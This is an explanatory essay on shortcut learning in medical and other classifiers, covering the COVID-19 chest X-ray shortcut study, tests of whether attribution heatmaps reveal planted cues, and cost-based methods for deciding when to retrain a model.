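Early in the pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. These groups had generally taken positive images from one source and negative images from another, so the networks could use any difference between the sources as a shortcut. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what they had learned. Their Dataset I also took the two classes from different sources. They intended Dataset II as a fairer test, with both classes from the same region of Spain.

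| | Dataset I | Dataset II |
|---|---|---|
| Source of negative images | ChestX-ray14: 112,120 images from one US hospital | PadChest: 96,270 images from one hospital in Valencia |
| Source of positive images | GitHub-COVID: 408 images from publications and websites | BIMCV-COVID-19+: 1,596 images from several hospitals in the Valencia region |
| AUC on held-out images from the same dataset | 0.992 | 0.995 |
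| AUC on the other dataset | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Since an AUC of 0.5 is chance, the networks trained on Dataset I lost about half of their advantage over chance on the other dataset. Those trained on Dataset II lost about 60%, even though that dataset's images came from one region. DeGrave and colleagues tested whether the network's complexity caused the drop, but simpler models had the same problem. They also considered whether the two datasets defined the disease differently, but the drop remained when they counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

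They then computed attributions with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The baselines were COVID-19-negative training images. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. They also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm, and arrows that appeared only in the GitHub-COVID images.

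To see which differences a network could exploit, DeGrave and colleagues trained generative networks to turn negative radiographs into convincing positive ones, and the reverse. The generated images often had different markers and borders, and the lungs became more or less opaque, as they would with real disease. The classifiers reliably assigned the generated images to the new class, so they must have used some of the altered features. But the generator changed many features at once, so this result doesn't show how much the classifiers relied on the markers and how much on the lungs.

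Editing one feature at a time gave more specific evidence. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image. The negative image's log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to just under 50%. The positive image's log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of about 99%. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker swap did, and the reported p-value implies that only four raised the negative image's score more.

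The shoulders tended to be higher in positive images. Moving them to the top corners of a negative image raised its log odds by about 6.5, more than nearly all random patches did. At a 50% threshold, none of these three edits would have changed the predicted class. The edits show that markers and positioning can strongly affect the output, but tests on individual images don't provide a flip rate.

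DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. About half of the performance disappeared on external data, and some of the rest could come from shortcuts that hold in both datasets. Patient sex and the direction of the X-ray beam are possible shortcuts of this kind, because networks trained to recognise them on one dataset did so on the other with an AUC of about 0.95 or more. But this doesn't show that the COVID-19 classifiers used either one. The conclusion is plausible, but the experiments don't measure how much of the performance came from genuine signs of disease.

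The study also did not test the classifiers that hospitals might have been using. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, other groups had published instructions instead of trained models, so the team built and audited hundreds of replicas. DeGrave said in an article by the Allen School (2021), the team's department at the University of Washington, that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent". Several hospitals had one of them, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of clinically viable models a year into the pandemic.

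### Who decides that a cue is illegitimate

These tests can show whether a classifier uses a cue, but not whether it should. The direction of the X-ray beam is a difficult case. In an anterior-posterior (AP) view, the beam enters through the front of the chest. Hospitals often take AP views with portable machines when patients are too ill to go to the X-ray department. In Dataset II, AP views made up 58.1% of the images in the COVID-19 source and 4.7% in the negative source. In Dataset I, the figures were 26% and 40%. An AP view would be strong evidence for COVID-19 in Dataset II and weak evidence against it in Dataset I. Some of these differences may come from how people assembled the datasets rather than how hospitals treated patients.

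Suppose one hospital uses its portable machine mainly for patients with suspected pneumonia. The AP view is medically informative there, and a classifier that uses it will be more accurate at that hospital. Since relevance depends on the task, as in the bird example from *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, the people responsible for the task should decide whether the classifier may use the AP view. In a hospital, these are the clinicians who will act on the output, with advice from the radiographers who know how the films are produced. In lending, a lawyer may have to forbid a cue even though it predicts repayment well.

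The clinicians' answer may depend on how they use the score. A doctor who expects it to describe the lungs, and who already knows that the patient was too ill to be moved, will count the same evidence twice if the score includes the AP view. DeGrave made a similar point to the Allen School about a network that infers COVID-19 from a patient's age. He said such a shortcut is "not wrong per se", but the doctor doesn't expect it and can't see it. For a tool that only sets the order in which a radiologist reads films, the AP view might be acceptable, preferably as a separate input that everyone can see.

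Even then, the approval should cover only the hospital where clinicians have checked the correlation. It would lapse if the hospital bought more portable machines and began using them for all patients.

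## How often attributions miss a shortcut or report a false one

An insertion test can show whether a classifier uses a marker, but only after someone suspects the marker. If the attributions miss a shortcut, the team may never test for it. If they suggest a false one, the team wastes time on a test, or retrains for nothing if it skips the test. Nobody knows all the shortcuts in a production model, so it is hard to measure how often either mistake happens there. Researchers therefore plant a cue in the training data, confirm that the resulting model uses it, and check whether the attributions point to it.

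### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), an earlier paper led by Adebayo, tests the more basic requirement that a heatmap should change when the model does. One test replaces the trained weights with random ones, all at once, layer by layer, or in a single layer. The other trains the same network on shuffled labels. Both tests remove what the network had learned about the task, so its heatmaps should look very different. The gradient of the invented radiograph classifier passes easily because it consists of the model's weights, 1.5 for the opacity and 3 for the marker.

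Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail to show whether a classifier uses a shortcut. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting heatmap by the Grad-CAM one. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes both methods as independent of the model's parameters and training data, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls them essentially edge detectors. A marker on a radiograph has sharp edges, so these methods would probably outline it whether or not the classifier used it.

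Methods that leave the gradients unmodified did better in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). For integrated gradients on an image network, the rank correlation between the original and new heatmaps fell close to zero once the last layer was randomized. But passing is only a minimum requirement, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass.

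### Planted cues in bird photographs

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, measured how much credit attributions give to a cue that the model must be using. They took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and altered only the images with a positive label, using a watermark, blur, pixel noise, a change in brightness or a shift in hue. Because the labels were random, a network could do better than chance only by using the alteration. With the true labels, it could have ignored the alteration and recognised the birds. Of 100 networks, 70% reached a test accuracy above 95%.

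For these networks, nearly all the attribution should fall on the altered region. Zhou and colleagues tested the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image), Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME (which fits a linear model to the network's predictions for many altered copies of one input). No method consistently met this standard. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. Random values would have put 40% there, so SHAP got about halfway from chance to a perfect result.

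The heatmaps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. The networks could use a missing watermark as evidence for the negative class, but the attributions assigned less importance to the place where it would have been. The missing-cue problem from the radiograph example therefore also occurs in deep networks.

Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible the cue was, for example by changing the watermark's font size. SHAP assigned more attribution to larger watermarks, but no other combination of method and cue showed a consistent trend. The opposite trend would be more useful to a reviewer, who needs more help with cues that are hard to see.

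### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues compared models that had learned a shortcut with models that hadn't. The three tasks were estimating bone age from 12,282 training radiographs of hands, grading arthritis from 5,778 radiographs of knees, and recognising ten breeds of dog. The researchers planted three cues: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each cue appeared with a single class, such as the pre-puberty class in hand radiographs. They used the flip rate to confirm which models relied on a cue, then computed heatmaps with the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.

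To compare heatmaps, they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Their measures cover three situations:

- **Known cue:** the similarity between a shortcut model's heatmap for an image with the cue and an ideal heatmap that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
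- **Unknown cue:** the similarity between the heatmaps of a shortcut model and a clean model for images without the cue. A high value is bad, because a reviewer who has only such images gets no warning.
- **False alarm:** the similarity between a clean model's heatmap for an image with the cue and either the shortcut model's heatmap or the ideal one. A high value is bad, because the clean model appears to use the cue.

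The table shows how closely the heatmaps for images with the tag resembled the ideal one. The first number in each cell is for models that used the tag, and the second is for models that didn't.

| Method | Bone age | Knee arthritis | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
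| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

A reviewer has to tell shortcut models from clean ones, and their scores differ by at most 0.21. The shortcut models score from 0.65 to 0.81 on bone age, but the clean models also score above 0.4 in every case. On the dog photographs, the difference is 0.07 or less, and with the plain gradient the clean models' heatmaps resemble the ideal one more closely than the shortcut models' do. Guided backpropagation has the highest scores in both columns, as one would expect from a method that outlines anything with sharp edges.

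Blur was much harder to detect. The shortcut models' heatmaps were only 0.13 to 0.35 similar to the ideal one. A separate appendix table gives 0.49 to 0.92 for bone-age models with blur, on a measure that Adebayo and colleagues don't define, so the exact size of the failure is uncertain. Even if a heatmap highlighted the whole background, a reviewer couldn't tell from it that blur was the reason, and OSCAR would work only if someone had already labelled the blur.

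The results for unknown cues are harder to interpret. On images without the tag, the similarity between the heatmaps of shortcut and clean models was 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert a reviewer, but on their own scale the lower values mean the heatmaps differed considerably. Heatmaps from two clean models trained from different starting weights might differ just as much, and the paper's tables don't include that comparison. The conclusion is still reasonable for practice, because a reviewer normally has no clean model to compare against.

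They advise computing attributions for inputs that contain the suspected cue, and for the class that the cue supports. A team that doesn't suspect a particular cue has to rely on its review set being varied enough to include such inputs.

### How 200 people used the explanations

SSIM can't show what a person would notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a user study. They asked 200 people to rate a dog-breed classifier from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). Some participants knew that the model might rely on irrelevant cues and others didn't. They saw either the predictions alone or the predictions with one of three kinds of explanation:

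- SmoothGrad heatmaps
- the training images with the most influence on a prediction
- scores from TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that someone has defined with example images

The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation | Not told of cues, clean model | Not told, shortcut model | Told of cues, clean model | Told, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
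| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only informed participants with TCAV scores rejected the shortcut model. They had a considerable advantage, because TCAV can score a tag only if someone has thought of it and collected examples of it.

Among participants who weren't told about possible cues, SmoothGrad heatmaps lowered the median rating for the shortcut model from 4 to 3, a statistically significant change, and left the median for the clean model at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a team that felt neutral about a faulty classifier might well deploy it. Telling participants what to look for didn't improve the result with SmoothGrad.

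The study has clear limits as a guide to production reviews because about half the participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning, and participants were not judging errors from a system they knew. The medians also look noisy, since informed participants who saw no explanation rated the shortcut model above the clean one. A radiographer who knows which machines leave markers might do better, but might also dismiss a familiar marker as part of the film.

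Adebayo and colleagues cite other user studies with similar findings. Alqaraawi and colleagues found that LRP heatmaps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but did little to help them predict its output on new images. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people struggled to spot a model's mistakes even when it was linear and they could see its coefficients.

### Information that people can't see

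Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps often contain evidence of a shortcut in a form that people can't recognise. They replaced the human reviewer with a second classifier that predicts from a heatmap whether the model it came from had learned a shortcut. The explainer divergence score is this classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 means the heatmaps contain no usable information.

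For each planted cue, they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without. Heatmaps from 70 models of each kind served to train the second classifier, and heatmaps from the other 30 of each kind served to test it. The images came from two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, and the attribution method was integrated gradients:

| Planted cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, other classes without the cue | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, other classes without the cue |
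|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square in a corner | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vertical stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The most surprising results are in the columns for other classes, whose images neither contained the cue nor belonged to the class it went with. On 3dshapes, the second classifier still identified nearly every shortcut model from heatmaps of these images, although Cardozo and colleagues could see no sign of the shortcut in those heatmaps. Learning a shortcut apparently also changed how the networks processed unrelated images.

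They also criticised the use of SSIM. In a test with artificial heatmaps, a perfect explanation scored 1.000 on the known-cue measure, and pure noise scored 0.965. The second classifier separated the two clearly, with an accuracy of 0.82 for perfect heatmaps and 0.51 for noise. The test is a good reason not to read a value such as 0.65 as a detection rate. It doesn't invalidate the results of Adebayo and colleagues, because SSIM values depend on the images, and they found almost no similarity between random images in their own setting.

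The reply corrects the claim that heatmaps contain no sign of an unknown shortcut, but it doesn't give a reviewer a way to find one. Cardozo and colleagues didn't test people. The cue was also unknown only in a limited sense, since the second classifier had learned from 70 models with exactly that cue. A team that could train those models would already suspect a particular cue, and inserting it into 200 images would take less work and test it more directly. The method would become useful for unknown cues if a classifier trained on squares and stripes could also recognise a model that had learned, say, a blur. The gap between the two collections suggests that photographs and radiographs may also be harder than drawn shapes.

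### Planted words

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) took short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, and inserted artificial words that determined the label. The shortcut was a single word, a word that counted only when another was present, or a pair of words whose order gave the label. The last two resemble ratings such as "7 / 10" in film reviews, a real shortcut in which no single token is enough to indicate the label.

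Bastings and colleagues added enough examples with planted words to make each dataset 20% larger. Models trained on the original data correctly classified 50% of texts containing the planted words. Models trained on the enlarged datasets got at least 99.7% right, so these models must have used the planted words. The researchers then measured precision, the share of top-ranked words that were planted, using the top word for single-word shortcuts and the top two for the others.

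The table gives the range over all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text in sequence:

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, by its length | 0.37 to 1.00 | 0.87 to 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.35 to 1.00 | 0.29 to 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.67 to 1.00 | 0.29 to 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder word as baseline | 0.71 to 1.00 | 0.47 to 0.99 |
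| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.66 to 1.00 | 0.59 to 1.00 |

The best method for one network can be among the worst for the other. Small choices also matter. In the first row, each word's score is the length of its gradient vector. Averaging the vector's components instead lowered BERT's precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. A reviewer who followed the common advice to prefer integrated gradients and left the baseline at zero would have missed most of the planted words in several of the BERT models.

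Methods that found a simple shortcut did not always find a harder one. On the LSTM, gradient times input always ranked a single planted word first, but its precision fell to 0.35 on long reviews when the shortcut needed two words. These figures come from one training run per model and cover only shortcuts made of specific words. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person could recognize a grammatical pattern from highlighted words.

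Attention weights, which Wang and colleagues used for most of their word rankings, did poorly in a similar test. Zhou and colleagues assigned random labels to beer reviews and changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative. The models exceeded 97% accuracy, which they could do only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but averaged only 10.3% of the attention over 11 training runs.

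Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before a review. The team trains a model that is certain to use a known cue, applies the planned attribution method and checks that it highlights the cue. Because the results vary so much with the network, the team should use the same architecture and the same kind of input as in production.

### Shortcuts of different strengths

Most of these experiments used models that relied on the cue almost completely. A production classifier may combine a shortcut with relevant evidence, like the hypothetical network that changed its prediction on 65% of films when a marker was added. Attributions would be more useful if they varied with how much the model relied on the shortcut.

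Zhou and colleagues tested this by preserving a share r of the original bird labels. The birds alone then allow an accuracy of at most r, and a near-perfect network has to get the rest from the planted cue. Averaging the cue's contribution over the two possible orders, as Shapley values do, gives it a share of the credit of at least

1.5 − r

At r = 0.5 the cue should receive all the attribution, and at r = 0.7 it should receive at least 80%. SHAP's attribution to watermarks correctly fell as r rose. Attribution to the other types of cue didn't follow this trend, even with SHAP.

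*Hide and Seek*, an October 2026 preprint by Tokas, Nair and colleagues, applies occlusion to named concepts, such as eyeglasses, rather than to pixels. The method uses a model trained on images and text to find photographs that show the concept. It then hides the patches that contain the concept and records how much the classifier's predicted probability changes.

Tokas and colleagues varied the strength of a shortcut by adding a coloured block, with a different colour for each class, to between 0% and 100% of the training images. They trained a classifier at each rate. As the block became more common, the classifiers relied on it more and their accuracy on images without it fell. A good attribution method should then assign less importance to the real concepts. Attributions from Hide and Seek fell as reliance on the block grew, with a correlation of 0.85 on photographs of faces and 0.82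 on everyday scenes. TCAV's correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, neither significant. Correlations for three versions of another method, which approximates the classifier with a simpler concept-based model, ranged from −0.84 to 0.71. The preprint gives the number of rates as four in one place and eleven in another, but its p-values fit eleven.

The result shows that some attributions can track the strength of a shortcut, but it provides little evidence that they can find one. None of the concepts described the block, so the method never identified it. The drop in credit for real concepts was visible only when several classifiers were compared, and a team usually has one. Anyone with labelled images that lack the block could also have seen the problem directly from the falling accuracy. The evidence also comes from the method's designers.

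### What a review does to the probability of a shortcut

None of these studies measures how often a team reviewing its own classifier would find a shortcut. An example with invented rates shows why the answer matters. Suppose that 30% of comparable classifiers have a serious shortcut, that a review finds it in 60% of those, and that a review wrongly reports one in 20% of the rest. For 100 classifiers, the expected results are:

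| | Review reports a shortcut | Review finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| No shortcut | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

If a review finds no shortcut, the probability that one exists is 12/68, or about 18%. If the review reports a shortcut, the probability is 18/32, or about 56%. A clean review is therefore mildly reassuring, and a reported shortcut is a good reason to run an insertion test before deciding whether to retrain.

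By Bayes' rule, a positive review multiplies the odds of a shortcut by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, here 0.6/0.2 = 3, for any starting probability. A clean review multiplies them by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If the detection rate only equals the false alarm rate, as it might for a cue like blur, both factors are 1 and the probability stays at 30% whatever the reviewer reports.

A second clean review would lower the probability of a shortcut from 18% to about 10% if its mistakes were independent of the first review's. But two people looking at the same heatmaps will tend to miss the same things, so the reduction would be smaller. An insertion test adds a different kind of evidence. If it confirmed 95% of real shortcuts and only 2% of false reports, a positive result would raise the probability from 56% to 98%, and a negative one would lower it to 6%, provided the review had named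 the right cue.

A team can estimate its own rates by extending the dry run to its reviewers. It trains some models with planted cues and some without, and gives them to reviewers who don't know which are which. Some of the cues should be hard to see, since a test with only bright tags would overstate the detection rate. A small trial gives an imprecise estimate. If reviewers found the shortcut in six of ten models, the 95% interval for the detection rate would run from 26% to 88%. With the same starting probability and false alarm rate as before, the probability of a shortcut after a clean review could be anywhere from 6% to 28%.

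## Deciding whether to retrain

Once tests have confirmed a shortcut and the people responsible for the task have ruled out the cue, the team has six options:

- keep the model and document the limit
- restrict where or how people use it
- send the cases most at risk to people
- correct the existing model
- retrain it
- withdraw it

The team can combine these options, for example by restricting the model now and releasing a retrained one later. Retraining is often the slowest and most expensive of them, and it doesn't always remove the shortcut.

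### The alternatives to retraining

Keeping the model is reasonable if conflicting cases are rare and errors on them do little harm. The team should document the cue, the affected cases and the error rate on them. It should also keep measuring the share of conflicting cases, because a rise could change the decision.

Restricting where the model is used works if the correlation fails only in places the team can identify. The invented radiograph classifier, for example, does no better than chance at the hospital where the marker is common but unrelated to disease. Excluding that hospital avoids most of the harm, until another hospital changes how it uses markers.

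Sending conflicting cases to people is hard because whether a case conflicts depends on its true class, which nobody knows yet. The team can only select cases by the cue, for example by sending every positive prediction on a film with a marker.

Selecting cases by low confidence instead can miss errors caused by a shortcut, because a classifier with a shortcut is often confidently wrong. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) withheld the least confident predictions of classifiers trained on five datasets with known spurious correlations. Average accuracy on the remaining predictions rose on all five datasets. But on CelebA, where gender is the spurious cue for hair colour, worst-group accuracy fell. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, withholding half the predictions raised worst-group accuracy from 65% to 75%, while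 the second-worst group improved from 77% to 95%. When they instead trained classifiers to be about equally accurate on all groups, withholding predictions raised accuracy in every group.

People also make mistakes on the cases they receive. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) examined the effect of hiding a model's likely errors from clinicians. The researchers used the correct answers to choose 28 of 135 predictions to withhold, and the model's average accuracy on these was 10%. Withholding them reduced the harm from automation bias, the tendency to follow a wrong prediction, but increased false negatives. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that if a model is least certain about under-represented groups, withholding uncertain predictions can widen existing disparities.

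A team that lacks the data or time to retrain can correct the existing model instead. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) reports that suppressing a network's internal representation of the shortcut cue, without changing its weights, substantially improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA.

Withdrawing the classifier is appropriate if its errors are serious and nothing else would control them quickly enough. The team should compare the classifier with whatever would replace it, since an unaided radiologist or an older model also makes errors.

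### When retraining can remove a shortcut

Retraining helps only if the new data or the new training objective breaks the spurious correlation. Retraining on the same mixture normally reproduces the shortcut. If the marker agrees with disease in 95% of both the old and the new radiographs, relying on the marker still lowers the training loss. The new data can even be worse than the old. If doctors tend to accept the classifier's output when they record a diagnosis, some of the shortcut's mistakes will become training labels.

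Adding data from another source can create a new spurious correlation. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to recognise diseases on chest X-rays from one hospital, then trained them again with a second hospital's data added. They measured both versions' accuracy separately for patients with and without the disease at each hospital. In 47 of 108 comparisons, worst-group accuracy was lower with the added data, even though half of the test groups came from the second hospital.

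The likely reason is that diseases were more common in some datasets than in others. Pneumonia appeared in 6.8% of the images in one dataset and 1.3% in another, so a network trained on both could use signs of the hospital to predict pneumonia. In 37 of the 47 comparisons, accuracy rose for patients whose label could be guessed correctly from their hospital and fell for the others. Compton and colleagues also discarded images until the disease was equally common at both hospitals. This often helped, but sometimes worst-group accuracy was lower than with either unbalanced training set.

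Before a full retraining, a team can check how well the cue alone predicts the label in the proposed training set. If it predicts the label as well as it did in the old data, and the training objective is the same, retraining is unlikely to help. If it predicts the label less well, the team can train a pilot model and measure its errors on held-out cases where the cue and the label conflict.

Performance estimates made without labels are a poor substitute for this test. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods for predicting a model's performance on new data, found that current methods fail on datasets whose groups have a strong spurious correlation between attribute and class, but not for groups without such a correlation.

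### The cost of retraining and the cost of errors

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, express the total cost of a retraining schedule as

C = eN × (α × R + Σₜ errorₜ), where α = c / (eN)

Here c is the cost of one retraining, e the cost of one error, N the number of predictions per period, R the number of retrainings and errorₜ the error rate in period t. If every prediction in a period were wrong, the errors would cost eN. An α of 0.1 therefore means that retraining costs as much as getting 10% of one period's predictions wrong. The cost c should include computing, data collection, staff time, validation and any approval.

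The error rates of future models are unknown, so Regol and colleagues forecast them:

1. Measure the error rate of each past model on its own period's data and on later data.
2. Fit a regression that predicts these error rates from the date of training, the date of use, the gap between them and a summary of how the data has changed. With only a few past models to learn from, they use a linear regression.
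3. Convert the forecasts into probability distributions, and use them to compute the distribution of total future cost with and without retraining now.
4. Retrain if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower with retraining than without.

Using the 95th percentile instead of the median guards against bad forecasts. It lowered costs on five of the six datasets where Regol and colleagues compared the two.

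They tested the rule against CARA, a cost-aware algorithm that Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, had proposed, and against ADWIN. ADWIN is a drift detector that raises an alarm when the older and newer parts of a recent window of data differ significantly. The table gives average results for a model that predicts whether electricity prices in New South Wales will rise or fall, with eN set to 1:

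| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast-based rule | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| CARA, threshold version | 0 | 2.78 | 0.33 | 2.73 |
| ADWIN, 5% significance | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

When retraining was expensive, the forecast-based rule almost matched perfect foresight. When retraining was cheap, the rule retrained less than half as often as it should have, and average accuracy was 75% instead of 83%. ADWIN, a drift detector, retrained equally often in both settings because it doesn't take the cost of retraining into account.

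Regol and colleagues' rule had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets. CARA had a slightly lower cost on the other, which was for predicting flight delays, although Regol and colleagues state that their rule consistently outperforms the alternatives. The rule also works with a rough estimate of α. On the dataset where they tested this, the total cost rose by more than 1% only when the estimate was far from the true value.

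They also prove that the best schedule over T periods never contains more than T − √(α/L) retrainings, where L is the largest difference in error rate between consecutive models on the same data. If this bound is below 1, the best schedule has no retraining. For example, if each new model is at most one percentage point better than the last and α is 0.9, the square root is about 9.5, so the bound for ten periods is about 0.5 and the team is better off keeping the original model.

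### CARA and drift-triggered retraining

CARA compares the cost of retraining with the cost of keeping an outdated model, which Mahadevan and Mathioudakis call staleness. To calculate staleness for each new input, it averages the model's errors on recent labelled cases, weighting them by their similarity to that input, so errors on cases unlike any new input count for little. It then subtracts the same weighted average computed on the model's training data. One version retrains when staleness exceeds a threshold, another when accumulated staleness does, and a third at regular intervals. The algorithm chooses the threshold or interval that would have cost least on past data.

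On another version of the electricity task, the threshold version of CARA retrained 2.4 times on average, compared with 20 times for ADWIN and 11.6 for DDM, a detector that monitors the error rate. Its total cost was 8% above that of perfect foresight, compared with 286% for ADWIN and 157% for DDM. CARA saved money mainly by retraining less often. The average results don't support the abstract's claim that CARA is more accurate than the detectors on real data. On electricity prices, its accuracy was 68%, compared with 72% for ADWIN and 73% for DDM, and on forest types it was 66%, compared with 80% for ADWIN.

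Drift-triggered retraining can also do worse than a fixed schedule. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, gave each policy a limited number of retrainings and modelled the delay before a new model takes effect. The table shows average accuracy after the drift on synthetic data, for models that didn't change between retrainings:

| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
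| Regular schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error rate above a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error threshold triggered most of its retrainings in response to random fluctuations before the drift began, while under gradual drift ADWIN triggered only 30% of the retrainings it was allowed. These results come from a linear classifier whose labels arrived immediately, so they may not apply to a deep network whose labels arrive late. Dasari also found that 190 of 428 features had shifted significantly in a collection of card transactions, but the fraud classifier did not consistently get worse.

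Some systems use a drift alarm to choose among several responses. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that retrains only if a drift alarm goes off, enough labels are available and measured accuracy has fallen. If the alarm goes off but either of the other conditions fails, the system alerts a person and keeps the current model. If a new model does worse in a trial on live traffic, the system restores the old one. The researchers had expected the framework to do at least as well as simpler policies everywhere, but policies that retrained frequently did better when retraining was cheap. At higher costs, the framework beat all three of detector-triggered retraining, scheduled retraining and no retraining on only 4 of 13 data streams.

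### What is different about a shortcut

All of these methods assume that a model starts out performing well and gets worse over time, but a shortcut may have caused errors since the first day. CARA counts only the rise in errors since training, so a shortcut's staleness is zero as long as the share of conflicting cases stays the same. The framework of Sadeghian and colleagues wouldn't call for retraining either, because accuracy has not fallen.

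The methods also tend to assume that fresh data produces a better model. CARA resets staleness to zero after every retraining, which would be wrong if the new model learned the same shortcut. The forecasts of Regol and colleagues avoid that assumption, but they extrapolate from earlier models. If those models all relied on the marker, the forecasts can't account for the benefit of a training set that breaks the correlation. Sadeghian and colleagues point out that a fall in the old model's accuracy doesn't measure how much better a new model would be.

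The cost formula still applies to a shortcut, but the team has to get the new model's error rates from a pilot on corrected data. The decision is usually about a single retraining, so the team can divide the cost of retraining by the monthly saving to find how many months it will take to pay for itself.

### A payback calculation

Suppose a classifier handles 10,000 cases a month, of which 8% are conflicting. All figures in this example are invented. The classifier is wrong on 40% of conflicting cases and 5% of the rest. A pilot suggests that retraining would reduce the error rate on conflicting cases to 10% but raise it to 6% on the rest, because the cue was also helping with ordinary cases.

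| | Cases a month | Errors now | Errors after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | 800 | 320 | 80 |
| Other | 9,200 | 460 | 552 |
| Total | 10,000 | 780 | 632 |

Retraining prevents 148 errors a month. If an error costs 100 and retraining costs 60,000, retraining saves 14,800 a month and recovers its cost in about four months. In the notation of Regol and colleagues, α is 60,000 / (100 × 10,000) = 0.06. Dividing α by the drop in the error rate, 0.0148, gives the same four months.

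For a share s of conflicting cases, the number of errors prevented each month is

10,000 × [0.30 × s − 0.01 × (1 − s)]

This makes the payback time very sensitive to s:

| Conflicting cases | Errors now | Errors after retraining | Monthly saving | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 570 | 608 | −3,800 | never |
| 5% | 675 | 620 | 5,500 | 11 months |
| 8% | 780 | 632 | 14,800 | 4 months |
| 20% | 1,200 | 680 | 52,000 | 5 weeks |

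Retraining adds errors when fewer than about 3.2% of examples are conflicting, so a test set with a different share of conflicting examples than production can lead to the wrong decision. If only 2% of the old held-out data is conflicting, the retrained model will have a 6.1% error rate on that data and the current model 5.7%, even though the retrained model would make fewer errors in production.

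The payback period starts when the new model goes into use. If 8% of cases are conflicting, each month spent collecting data or waiting for approval costs another 14,800 in avoidable errors. Retraining won't pay for itself if the team plans to replace the whole system within four months of the new model's release.

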